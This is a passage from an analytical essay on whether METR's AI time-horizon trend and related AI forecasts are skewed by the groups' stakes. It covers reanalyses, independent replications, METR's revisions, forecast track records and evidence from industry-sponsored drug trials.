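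Researchers who know that strangers will rerun their numbers have a reason to choose an analysis they can defend. That incentive is weaker for decisions made before the data is collected. A reader can drop tasks from METR's suite and see how the results change, as the HCAST contributor did, but can't add tasks that METR never wrote. Readers also can't check evidence that METR isn't free to publish, such as most of what it found informative in its assessment of Anthropic.

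The same limit applies to results against interest. A few of them look reassuring, but their weight depends on how many others exist. Take an invented case in which a group's research would, on average, produce four unwelcome results over some period. An honest group publishes them all, while a biased one quietly shelves half, so the averages are four and two. If the numbers vary at random in the usual way for rare events (a Poisson distribution), the chance of seeing exactly three published is

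$$\frac{e^{-4}\,4^3}{3!} \approx 0.20 \quad\text{for the honest group and}\quad \frac{e^{-2}\,2^3}{3!} \approx 0.18 \quad\text{for the biased one.}$$

Three unwelcome results therefore rule out a group that suppresses every unwelcome result, but they barely help to tell these two apart. METR would also have found it hard to withhold the 2025 trial's results, because 16 developers and 88 outside forecasters knew about the trial. An awkward internal analysis would be easier to withhold because no outsiders would know about it.

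This incentive is limited because sceptics can reward a group only for accuracy they can see, and nobody has a true time horizon to compare METR's figure with. In the meantime, METR earns trust by seeming careful, partly by admitting limitations. Such admissions can also make AI progress seem more dramatic. Kinniment and colleagues were being candid about their method when they wrote in a title that AI capabilities were "getting harder to measure", but Coast FM turned the difficulty into a headline about how fast AI was moving.

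### Sceptics have stakes too

METR's critics also have an intellectual stake, because people who have publicly doubted AI progress would look better if its chart turned out to be wrong. Some sceptics also design metrics. François Chollet, a researcher who has criticised the idea that larger language models will lead to general intelligence, devised ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that require no specialist knowledge. The foundation behind it, ARC Prize, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. According to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the series aims to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and that goal. Its designers therefore look for things that people can do and AI can't, whereas METR looks for tasks that AI will probably manage within a year or two.

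The foundation has been open about what it hoped to show. ARC Prize (2024) described its contest as a million-dollar experiment to test whether AGI needs new ideas, and presented the second version of the puzzles with "Scale is not enough." After nobody won the $600,000 grand prize in five months, the technical report *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) treated this as strong evidence that the solution didn't yet exist. A year later ARC Prize (2025) still held that AGI needed new ideas, while ranking the arrival of reasoning models alongside the invention of language models. This thesis is hard to refute with the benchmark, because the organisers can take failure on the puzzles as evidence that AI needs a new idea and success as evidence that one has arrived.

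In March 2026 the foundation launched a third version, which it describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player has to work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game without instructions. People could solve all of the games. In July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* emphasized the "scandalous" 7.8% scored by OpenAI's latest model. Two months later GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, or 99.9% with different software around it, and it needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the scores that the foundation released in December.

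| Model | Standard set-up | Set-up adapted to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In the standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write from one move to the next. The adapted set-up also preserves its hidden reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored 70% in the standard set-up and 100% in the adapted one on the same games. In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) attributed the higher score to the software. Both set-ups are defensible, since the standard one compares companies on equal terms and the adapted one is a better guide to what a system can achieve. Sceptics and enthusiasts can therefore cite different scores for the same model.

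ARC Prize put both of GPT-6 Astra's scores at the top of its announcement, though they went against its interests as much as the slowdown result went against METR's. It has also kept reporting on the second version of its test as the winning score in its contest rose from 24% to 91% in a year. It plans a fourth version for early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. Like other test makers, ARC Prize has good reason to retire a test that AI can pass, but if it always replaces such tests with ones that AI fails, its newest chart will always show a large gap.

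Chollet's scepticism didn't produce a shallow trend, however. The best ARC-AGI-3 score under the standard set-up passed 80% within nine months of the launch.

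## Whether outsiders find the same trend

ARC Prize doesn't score its puzzles in human working time, so its results can't confirm or contradict METR's doubling time. Other people have tried to check that figure directly. If METR's choices made its trend too steep or too regular, people without its stake should find slower or less regular growth. The more of METR's work a study replaces, the more it can test. A study that only reruns the statistics still relies on METR's tasks, timings and scoring, which a study can avoid by writing new tasks and timing new people.

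### New analyses of METR's data

METR treats the average human time for each task as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for the small number of attempts behind each average, the failed attempts, and the tasks that nobody completed. The intervals around the horizons widened by 14%. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, or about three weeks for a doubling time of seven months.

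ErnestScribbler couldn't test one possible bias without more data from METR. If stronger baseliners did the harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and METR would be understating growth.

In another reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) tested whether the growth has to be exponential. Moss estimated the difficulty of every task and the ability of every model together, and got a doubling time of 4.3 months for recent models, close to METR's own figure. But exponential growth, a straight line on the logarithmic scale, fitted about as well as an accelerating curve, a flexible power law and a curve that levels off. The straight line reaches month-long tasks in September 2028 and the accelerating curve in November 2027, while the curve that levels off almost never reaches them. Someone from METR replied that the alternatives would fit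 the results since 2019 badly, but when Moss added the older models, the data still didn't favour one shape. METR's data are therefore weak evidence that growth will stay regular, though they are good evidence that it has been fast.

Moss also thought METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Moss admitted misdescribing METR's method but kept the lower estimates. Careful analysts can therefore disagree greatly about how long a horizon is while agreeing about how fast it grows.

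Nguyen and Fithian, who are statisticians at Berkeley, raised a different problem for a constant doubling time with their finding that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. They refitted METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models with the equation

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta f(\log_2 t),$$

where *α* is a model's ability and *f* converts human time *t* into difficulty for AI. They let *f* bend instead of keeping METR's straight line, which better predicted the results on tasks they had held back.

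Suppose AI ability rises steadily, at a pace that normally doubles the horizon every 7 months, but each doubling of task length between 2 and 30 minutes adds only a quarter of the usual difficulty. The horizon would cross that stretch, which contains 3.9 doublings, in about 7 months instead of 27, then return to its old pace. Anyone who measured the doubling time during those months would get less than two months, although AI ability had not sped up. Horizon growth could speed up or slow down in the same way on tasks longer than METR has tested, because nobody knows the shape of *f* there.

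METR's chart doesn't show a jump like this. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's published horizons, after rescaling, match Nguyen and Fithian's estimates of ability almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.996), and more closely than they match the pair's corrected horizons. METR's straight-line assumption seems to have produced a good measure of ability, but not quite in hours of human work. It also made the trend more regular than a more accurate conversion into human time would have. This somewhat supports the suspicion that METR's choices favour a smooth trend, but a straight line is a common starting point, and METR had also tried fitting a separate curve for each model, which didn't improve the predictions. Nguyen and Fithian say they don't challenge the exponential growth.

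*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an outside analysis of METR's data, found a much steeper trend. It calculated the task length at which a model's success rate falls below that of the human baseliners. This length doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. Much of the difference comes from the definition. Suppose that the log-odds of success fall with task length at a rate *b* for models and at a slower rate *c* for people. An improvement of size *a* in the models then lengthens the 50% horizon by *a*/*b*, but moves the crossing point by *a*/(*b* − *c*), which is always more. The human success rates are also doubtful, because METR's pay scheme encouraged people to give up on hard tasks. METR had good reasons not to lead with this measure, but a group that wanted the most alarming result could have used the same data to publish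 a trend more than three times as fast.

### Why so few tasks matter

All these analyses use METR's small task suite, which in 2025 had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model when METR introduced the metric, succeeded in about 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours. It failed every attempt at the roughly six tasks of two to four hours, most of which came from computer-security contests. METR put the model's horizon at 59 minutes, but replacing a few tasks could have changed that estimate considerably.

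The formula behind METR's curve gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. If a suite has *k* tasks for every doubling of length, and a model either passes or fails each one, the standard error of its horizon, measured in doublings, is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{k\beta}},$$

where *β* is the steepness of the curve per doubling. METR's 80% horizons are about five times shorter than its 50% horizons, which implies a *β* of about 0.6. Fourteen tasks spread over two doublings make *k* equal to 7, so the standard error is about half a doubling. The 95% interval would then run from roughly half the estimate to twice the estimate.

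METR's actual intervals are often wider, partly because models tend to pass or fail related tasks together. In March 2026 Cotra put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warned that month that its results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices as models solved more of the suite. The human times for long tasks are also uncertain. The statistician who replied to Moss thought only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had timed baselines, and recalled hearing that, for some tasks with both a guess and a timing, only 60% of the guesses were within a factor of three of the measured time.

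Adding more tasks of the same kind would narrow the intervals, but neither that nor reanalysis can show whether METR chose the right kind. The agreement among reanalysts is also less impressive than it looks, because analysts who use the same scores and task lengths will usually find similar trends. Suppose a suite's tasks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 second to 30 hours, a range of 16.7 doublings. Under almost any sensible method, a model that solves the easier half will have a horizon of about five and a half minutes, and solving each additional 6 percentage points of the tasks will double it. If METR had picked long tasks that happened to suit AI, all of these analysts would reproduce the bias.

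### Replacing the tasks

Testing whether METR's choice of tasks affects the trend requires using different tasks. Several other groups have made separate measurements, but Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* only reproduces METR's figures.

*WeirdML Time Horizons* uses 17 unusual machine-learning problems, such as training a program to recognise a shape among scattered points. Its author couldn't afford to time people, so he or she had four language models estimate how long a typical AI researcher would take. The time horizons of ten leading models released between June 2023 and February 2026 doubled every 4.8 months (95% interval 3.8 to 5.8).

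This supports METR's finding of fast growth, but the estimates of how long the tasks take humans are weak. The language models' estimates sometimes differed more than tenfold. The author's guesses for three of the tasks were three to eight times shorter, and rescaling to match them lengthened the doubling time to 5.7 months. That correction changed the result by nearly a fifth, more than any of ErnestScribbler's corrections changed METR's result.

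*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) combined METR's results with benchmarks in programming, machine learning, professional work and computer security. Most of the team work at the Mila institute and McGill University in Canada. They inferred each task's difficulty from which models solved it, and found a doubling time of about six months. They used METR's human times to convert difficulty into hours, so the result is only partly independent, although they describe it as independent validation. If METR's times stretched the logarithmic scale by 10%, growth would look 10% too fast in *BRIDGE*'s results as well.

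Security researchers have used METR's method with tasks from their own field. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* reports a doubling time of about five months, although the best models had reached a horizon of only six minutes. Its author, Peters (2025), later acknowledged in *Extending cyber task horizons* relying heavily on AI to estimate the human times and taking all the longer tasks from competitions. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, involved ten professional security experts in its tests. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus found a doubling every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. Both doubling times are longer than METR's for similar periods, by roughly a third or more. The difference could mean that METR chose tasks on which AI improves unusually fast, or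 that AI is improving more slowly at security than at other programming.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote its own security tasks and timed human experts on more than a third of them. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a doubling time of 4.7 months at 80% success from late 2024 to February 2026. AISI calculated 4.2 months from METR's results for roughly the same period. Its own estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when it left out any one model. AISI also limited how much text each model could process per task, which probably made growth look slower, because newer models benefit most from a higher limit.

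This is some of the best outside support for METR's recent pace. But AISI's estimate was still eight months in November 2025, and a few new models then nearly halved it. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview later solved all six on every attempt.

METR's own comparison of many fields found similar growth but horizons that differed more than a hundredfold, though it isn't an outside check. Nguyen and Fithian note that in one of those fields, understanding video, how long a task took people was a poor guide to whether AI would succeed at it. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles and cautions that the horizons depend on the choice of people and tasks. Like METR's work, most of these studies mostly use tasks with answers that a program can check, so they could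 all overstate progress on less clear-cut work.

### Replacing the scoring

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) took more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's descriptions of occupations and had experienced workers make over 60,000 judgements of AI answers. An answer succeeded if a manager would accept it without edits. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the horizon doubled every 2.7 months, faster than on METR's tasks.

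On its own, that figure suggests that METR has been too cautious. But in the same data the failure rate took more than two years to halve. Both results are possible because success fell only slightly as tasks got longer. The doubling time in the researchers' model is

$$D = \frac{b\,\log_{10}2}{\delta},$$

where *δ* is how fast success improves, in log-odds per month, and *b* is how much it falls when a task becomes ten times longer. A small *b* produces a short doubling time even if models improve slowly. Mertens and colleagues found a *b* of 0.27 on their own tasks and 1.08 on METR's. With the same rate of improvement but METR's steeper slope, their doubling time would be four times as long, or 10.8 months. That is about two and a half times Moss's figure for METR's tasks.

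AI therefore seems to have improved more slowly on these tasks than on METR's, even though its doubling time was shorter. This comparison is rough, since inconsistent judges would also make improvement look slower. Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by success rates because a flat curve can make the doubling time misleading. Their set of tasks is also limited, because they used GPT-4 to select tasks on which AI might save time, put all the necessary information in the instructions, and asked for answers of no more than 700 words. It leaves out much of the work that involves files, software or other people.

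Some AI companies have started to publish results from their own staff's work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents are affecting its research. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

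*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data from OpenAI and Google with estimates of the same models' time horizons on METR's scale. At 80% success, the METR-style estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the horizon on Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than it would have if it had followed METR's extrapolated trend. Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work.

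But Naam inferred the METR-style horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, so part of the gap could come from the conversion. Naam acknowledges that some tasks staff give to AI may be impossible. If 15% were impossible, a model would need to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On a curve as steep as METR's, that would make its horizon about five times shorter. Staff may also delegate harder work as models improve, which would hide some of the improvement. The comparison is good evidence that METR's horizons overstate what AI can reliably do in a real job. It is weaker evidence about the trend, because it covers only a few months and the mix of tasks may have changed.

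### How independent the outsiders are

Kinniment and colleagues now put METR's own estimate of the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Most outside estimates for recent years are somewhat longer, but many of the people who made them have some connection to METR or the AI safety community.

| Study | Recent doubling time | Source of human times | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moss | 4.3 months | METR | Published on LessWrong |
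| Liu and colleagues | About 6 months | Conversion based on METR's times | Used METR's data |
| *WeirdML Time Horizons* | 4.8 months | Language models' estimates | METR supports the benchmark |
| Lyptus Research | 5.7 months | Tests with ten experts | AI safety firm |
| AISI | 4.7 months | Timings and expert estimates | Donor to METR |
| Mertens and colleagues | 2.7 months | Workers' estimates | Funded partly by Open Philanthropy |

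Open Philanthropy is the former name of Coefficient Giving, Cotra's previous employer. Nguyen and Fithian thank a METR researcher and the AI safety community for discussions. These ties don't show that anyone adjusted a result. An analyst on LessWrong can also gain attention by finding a serious mistake in a famous chart, and some of METR's most detailed critics have published there. The more important limitation is that nearly all these analysts adopted METR's basic idea of measuring AI by the length of human tasks, and few could afford to time many people doing those tasks.

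### The missing study

A stronger test would use tasks and human completion times from a group that has no stake in fast progress, or that expects slow progress. The group could draw tasks at random from records of finished work, hire specialists with no connection to METR, and use judges who don't know which answers came from AI. It would need to choose the tasks and the analysis before running any models.

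Over two years, a time horizon that doubles every 7 months doubles 3.4 times, and one that doubles every 10 months doubles 2.4 times. To tell these apart, a study would need to measure the horizons of an old and a new model, each with a standard error of about a quarter of a doubling. Under the earlier formula, that requires about 27 tasks for each doubling of task length, or roughly 300 tasks between one minute and 32 hours. Paying people $100 an hour for three successful attempts at every task would cost about $370,000, not counting failed attempts. A university or government agency could afford this, but few bloggers could.

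A group of sceptics might choose tasks that AI is unusually bad at, so it would be better for METR and its critics to each supply half the tasks. Both sides could agree on the timing and scoring in advance and commit to publishing whatever they found. If horizons grew equally fast on both halves, the choice of tasks probably would not explain METR's trend. If they grew faster on METR's half, the difference would be the first direct estimate of how much the two sides' preferences affect the result.

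## Whether revisions and forecast errors lean one way

Until someone runs a study like that, the groups' own records can serve as a weaker test. METR has revised its trend several times, and its early forecasts are now old enough to compare with what happened. If METR's errors are random, its corrections should make progress look slower about as often as faster, and its forecasts should sometimes overestimate progress and sometimes underestimate it.

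For a forecast of the time horizon, the signed error is easiest to read in doublings:

$$e = \log_2\frac{\text{measured horizon}}{\text{forecast horizon}}$$

A forecast gives a positive *e* if it was too slow and a negative *e* if it was too fast. If the measured horizon is twice the forecast, *e* is 1.

A handful of cases is only weak evidence that revisions or forecast errors lean one way. If each revision were equally likely to make progress look faster or slower, three in a row would all make it look faster one time in eight. Forecast errors in the same direction also tend to occur together. If AI progress speeds up in 2026, nearly everyone who extended the old trend in 2025 will have forecast too little progress, so twenty of these errors are hardly more informative than one.

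### METR's revisions

METR made and announced each of these changes itself.

| Date | What changed | Effect on the trend | Could real acceleration explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | The task suite grew from 170 to 228 tasks | Doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days | No, because METR was re-measuring existing models |
| March 2026 | METR removed a faulty setting from its curve fits | Recent horizons fell by up to 20%, which lengthens the doubling time slightly | No |
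| November 2026 | METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and newer models | Doubling time of about 3.6 months | Yes, at least in part |

In January, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others. It listed old and new horizons for seven models. The horizons of all five models from 2025 rose, by between 7% and 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 from 2023 fell by 35% and 57%, which made the trend steeper.

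The revision lowered the figure for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 and raised the figure for Claude Opus 4.5, released two years later, from 289 minutes to 320. This increased the number of doublings between them from 5.1 to 6.5, and about nine tenths of that increase came from GPT-4's lower figure.

METR changed its testing software at the same time, but this explains only a small part of the differences. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher on the old software than on the new, which METR took as evidence that they were somewhat sensitive to the setup. METR also tested the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on the old software, so the switch can't explain that model's 35% fall. METR attributes most of the changes to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI in the range that includes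 GPT-4's horizon, so changing a few tasks there could move its horizon a long way.

METR added existing tasks that had missed the 2025 paper and later passed its quality checks, a reason unrelated to the trend. It also published the old and new trends side by side. It understated the difference by calling progress 20% more rapid, since a doubling time about a fifth shorter means growth is about 26% faster. But METR conceded that it had updated the suite "without having a rigid selection criteria", so nobody can rule out that knowing how models performed affected which tasks went in.

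January's revision shortened the doubling time for the trend since 2023 by 20%. The March correction went in the opposite direction. It fixed a setting that had penalised steep curves, lowering weak models' time horizons and raising strong models'. If the correction reduced Opus 4.5's horizon by 20% and left GPT-4's unchanged, the doubling time between them would lengthen by about 5%.

When METR explained the mistake, it also tried other reasonable analyses, and most of them lowered the recent horizons further. Using only private tasks cut the published horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model at the time, from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Fitting other curves reduced recent models' horizons by up to 35%. Errors in the human completion times probably inflate the longest horizons too, because the tasks listed as longest are likely to include many overestimates. METR's rough correction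 for this lowered horizons by about another 30%, though METR couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

In one of these checks, METR altered Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one. In METR's formula, failing a few very easy tasks flattens the curve of success rate against task length, so the curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

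This is the clearest lean in METR's record, because many of the alternatives it didn't adopt would make the newest models it measured look weaker. But the same alternatives often raise the 80% horizons, by as much as 100%, so METR has probably been understating what models can do reliably. The effect on the slope is also modest. Cutting only Opus 4.6's horizon by 35% would lengthen the doubling time since late 2023 by about 9%.

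The direction of the November update is less clear. Kinniment and colleagues reported a figure of 3.6 months, which is shorter than January's figure for models since 2023 (4.3 months) but longer than the one for models since 2024 (2.9 months). The update added new tasks and new models at the same time, and only a comparison of the same models on both suites, like the one in January, can separate their effects.

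Some of the speed-up since 2024 is probably real. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of the four metrics it checked. The exception was WeirdML, where models had no external tools and Epoch had only about a year of earlier data. METR's update also included some results that make AI look weak. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

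### How METR's 2025 trend has held up

When METR introduced the metric in March 2025, the leading model had a horizon of about an hour, and the headline doubling time was seven months. Twenty months later, the horizon should have been

$$1\ \text{hour} \times 2^{20/7} \approx 7.2\ \text{hours}.$$

Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026, on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon projected from the headline trend was too short by a factor of 3.7, or 1.9 doublings. Even the fastest doubling time in the 2025 paper's 95% interval, 166 days, would have given only about 13 hours.

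METR's headline figure erred on the cautious side, which counts against a simple charge of exaggeration. METR had also published a much more accurate figure, but less prominently. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) repeated that the pace had possibly quickened to a doubling every four months in 2024. Extending that pace gives 32 hours, which is too high by less than a fifth. The headline figure was less accurate because METR preferred the longer and smoother series.

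METR designed both the forecast and its scoring, however, so the new tasks might have inflated the result. To account for the whole gap, those tasks would have to make horizons look 3.7 times too long. A change of tasks can have an effect that large, since the January revision multiplied the ratio of GPT-5's horizon to the November 2023 GPT-4's by 3.7. But it changed the ratio between the horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the forecast's starting point, by only about 3%.

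The forecast had also failed before METR introduced the November tasks. The seven-month trend implied a horizon of about 3 hours by February 2026. METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released that month, and even the lower bound of the 95% interval was 5.3 hours. With only the private tasks, the estimate was still more than twice the forecast. Outsiders who wrote their own tasks, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, found similarly fast growth.

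Other forecasts of METR's metric have been both too high and too low. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled seeing reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an 8-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, reached 2 hours 17 minutes. Greenblatt concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate but had no very large jumps.

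| Forecast | Forecast horizon | Measured horizon | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's seven-month trend | 7 hours in November 2026 | Up to 27 hours | Too slow |
| METR's possible four-month pace | 32 hours in November 2026 | Up to 27 hours | Slightly too fast |
| Greenblatt's very fast case | 8 hours by August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | Too fast |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours by the end of 2026 | Up to 27 hours in November | Slightly too slow |
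| Cotra, March 2026 | More than 100 hours by the end of 2026 | Up to 27 hours in November | Too fast so far |

In January, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. By March, Cotra thought this much too conservative because of Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, while warning readers not to take that number literally. Horizons would have to double 1.9 times to get from 27 hours to 100, which would take nearly seven months at METR's latest pace, but the November update came out less than six weeks before the end of the year. The January forecast now looks better than the March one. Cotra made the March forecast after joining METR, and it erred in the direction that METR's critics would expect, but it is a single case and an unusually noisy measurement prompted it.

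### The AI Futures Project changes its mind

The AI Futures Project's dates have moved a long way in both directions. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists its leaders' median dates for artificial general intelligence. Kokotajlo's was 2027 when work on the *AI 2027* scenario began, 2028 when the project published it in April 2025, and December 2030 by January 2026. Lifland's moved from 2031 to 2035 between April 2025 and January 2026, partly because the project corrected its model. The project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier models had.

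The delays were embarrassing. The *Guardian* reported that a leading expert had pushed back the timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". The project complained that several newspapers had compared the year it used to consider most likely with its new median, which made the change look bigger than it was, but it kept the later dates.

Forecast dates moved earlier again in 2026. In April the AI Futures Project moved its medians about a year and a half earlier, partly because of METR's January revision, and in August it moved them slightly earlier still. Then, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather have AI researchers and no people than the world's best human researchers and no AI.

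Kokotajlo's forecasts therefore moved later four times in a row, from February 2025 to January 2026, and then earlier three times in a row. The milestones differ somewhat, but the direction is clear. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, seven revisions would include at most one reversal only about one time in nine. If a forecaster took full account of each new piece of evidence, others could not use past revisions to predict the next one. Runs like these suggest that the forecaster adjusts too little at a time, whichever way the evidence points, rather than always preferring early dates.

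The project has also graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, and found it too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario predicted that models would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. Averaging the individual predictions would have given a pace of 75%, and taking their median would have given 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo led with 65% because they thought averaging by category was sounder.

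They also disclosed an error in the time-horizon graph they had published with the scenario. METR's measured time horizons at 80% success were rising at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from their model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had drawn. In this case, the error made the forecast more striking. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated that actual progress was at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

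The November update deserves more suspicion than the others because it returned the forecast to the year in the project's most famous title. METR's assessment of Anthropic contributed most to the update. Lifland and colleagues used it to estimate that AI was speeding up overall progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their own model had put the chance of a speed-up of that size below 4%.

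A surprise like that can mean that either the model or the measurement was wrong. Suppose someone believed the 4%, and thought METR was five times as likely to report such a speed-up if it was real than if it wasn't. The report would raise their odds that the speed-up was real from 1:24 to 5:24, a probability of only 17%. Even odds would require the report to be 24 times as likely if the speed-up was real. The report might be that reliable, but Anthropic's redactions leave few readers able to judge.

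Besides the report, Lifland and colleagues used several simpler extrapolations, including one from Anthropic's published figures on how much of its research AI had automated. These gave dates between late 2027 and mid-2028. They warned that they had written quickly and might have made modelling errors, but thought errors were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

### A survey of 421 forecasters

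A larger group's forecasts better show whether people with this outlook consistently overestimate AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers an AI Digest survey in which 421 people predicted results for the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would turn out extremely badly.

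| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

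The median forecast was too low on four of the five benchmarks, though only slightly on two of them. If errors were equally likely in either direction, at least four of five would fall on the same side three times in eight, so this is no evidence of a lean. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher scores than the rest but were about as accurate overall.

The AI Futures Project and Epoch both helped write up the results, and METR and Epoch had each made one of the benchmarks. But none of these groups controls AI companies' revenue, and the forecasters made one of their largest errors there, predicting about half the actual figure. They also expected the public to be about three times as worried about technology as it was. Their worldview may have made them overestimate how widely others would come to share it, though it didn't make them overestimate everything.

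### Outcomes that none of these groups score

Another way to check METR's trend is against outcomes the forecasting groups don't control, such as the number of famous mathematical problems that AI solves or a country's output per hour of work. But these outcomes can support opposite conclusions. If AI solved many of these problems in a short time, the trend would seem to understate progress, while slow productivity growth would make the trend seem irrelevant.

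Both could happen at once even if METR's trend were accurate. A famous problem only has to be solved once, and mathematicians can check the proof. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of a thousand has a 63% chance of solving the problem within a thousand attempts. But a model with the same success rate at accounting would get about 999 of every thousand answers wrong. The number of solved problems can also jump without a sudden change in ability. If many famous problems are about equally hard, steadily improving models will solve none for years and then many at once.

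Productivity has the opposite difficulty, because the parts of a job that AI can't do limit the gain from the parts it can. If AI does a fraction *f* of a job *k* times as fast as a person, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-f+f/k}.$$

When *f* is one half, an AI that is 10 times as fast speeds up the job 1.8 times, and one that is 100 times as fast speeds it up 2.0 times. A capability metric could record that tenfold improvement while the employer hardly noticed it. The affected workers may also be a small part of the economy. If people who account for 3% of all working hours became twice as productive over three years, national output per hour would grow about one percentage point a year faster. Ordinary swings in the figures could hide much of that increase.

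Data from inside AI companies make a fairer comparison, because the work is closer to METR's tasks. Naam found that the time horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario were 111 times as long as the 80%-success horizon OpenAI measured on its own staff's work, and 114 times as long as Google's. As in Naam's comparison with METR's scale, staff may have given the models some impossible tasks, which would shorten the measured horizons. But they would have to shorten them more than 100-fold to explain the gap, so the scenario very probably overstated what AI could reliably do in these companies.

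Naam doesn't accuse anyone of slanting the numbers, and calls many of the forecasters' predictions "stunningly accurate". Naam's explanation is that tasks with a clear right answer are the easiest for evaluators to score. This would bias results in one direction, but a sceptic who used automatic scoring would have the same bias.

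## What similar conflicts have done in other fields

Naam's explanation doesn't depend on a conflict of interest, and METR's own record isn't enough to judge how much such conflicts usually matter. Other fields are a better guide, because people with and without a stake in the result have often measured the same thing. The stake may be money, a test the researchers designed, a treatment they believe in or a political opinion.

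### Who pays for a drug trial

Medicine has the most evidence. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers, compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the other studies found that the product worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would.

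Sponsored studies did as well as other studies on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which keeps people in a trial from knowing who gets which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their results less often. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. It counted favourable results and conclusions, but couldn't estimate how much sponsors inflated a drug's benefit because the papers reported effect sizes in too many different ways.

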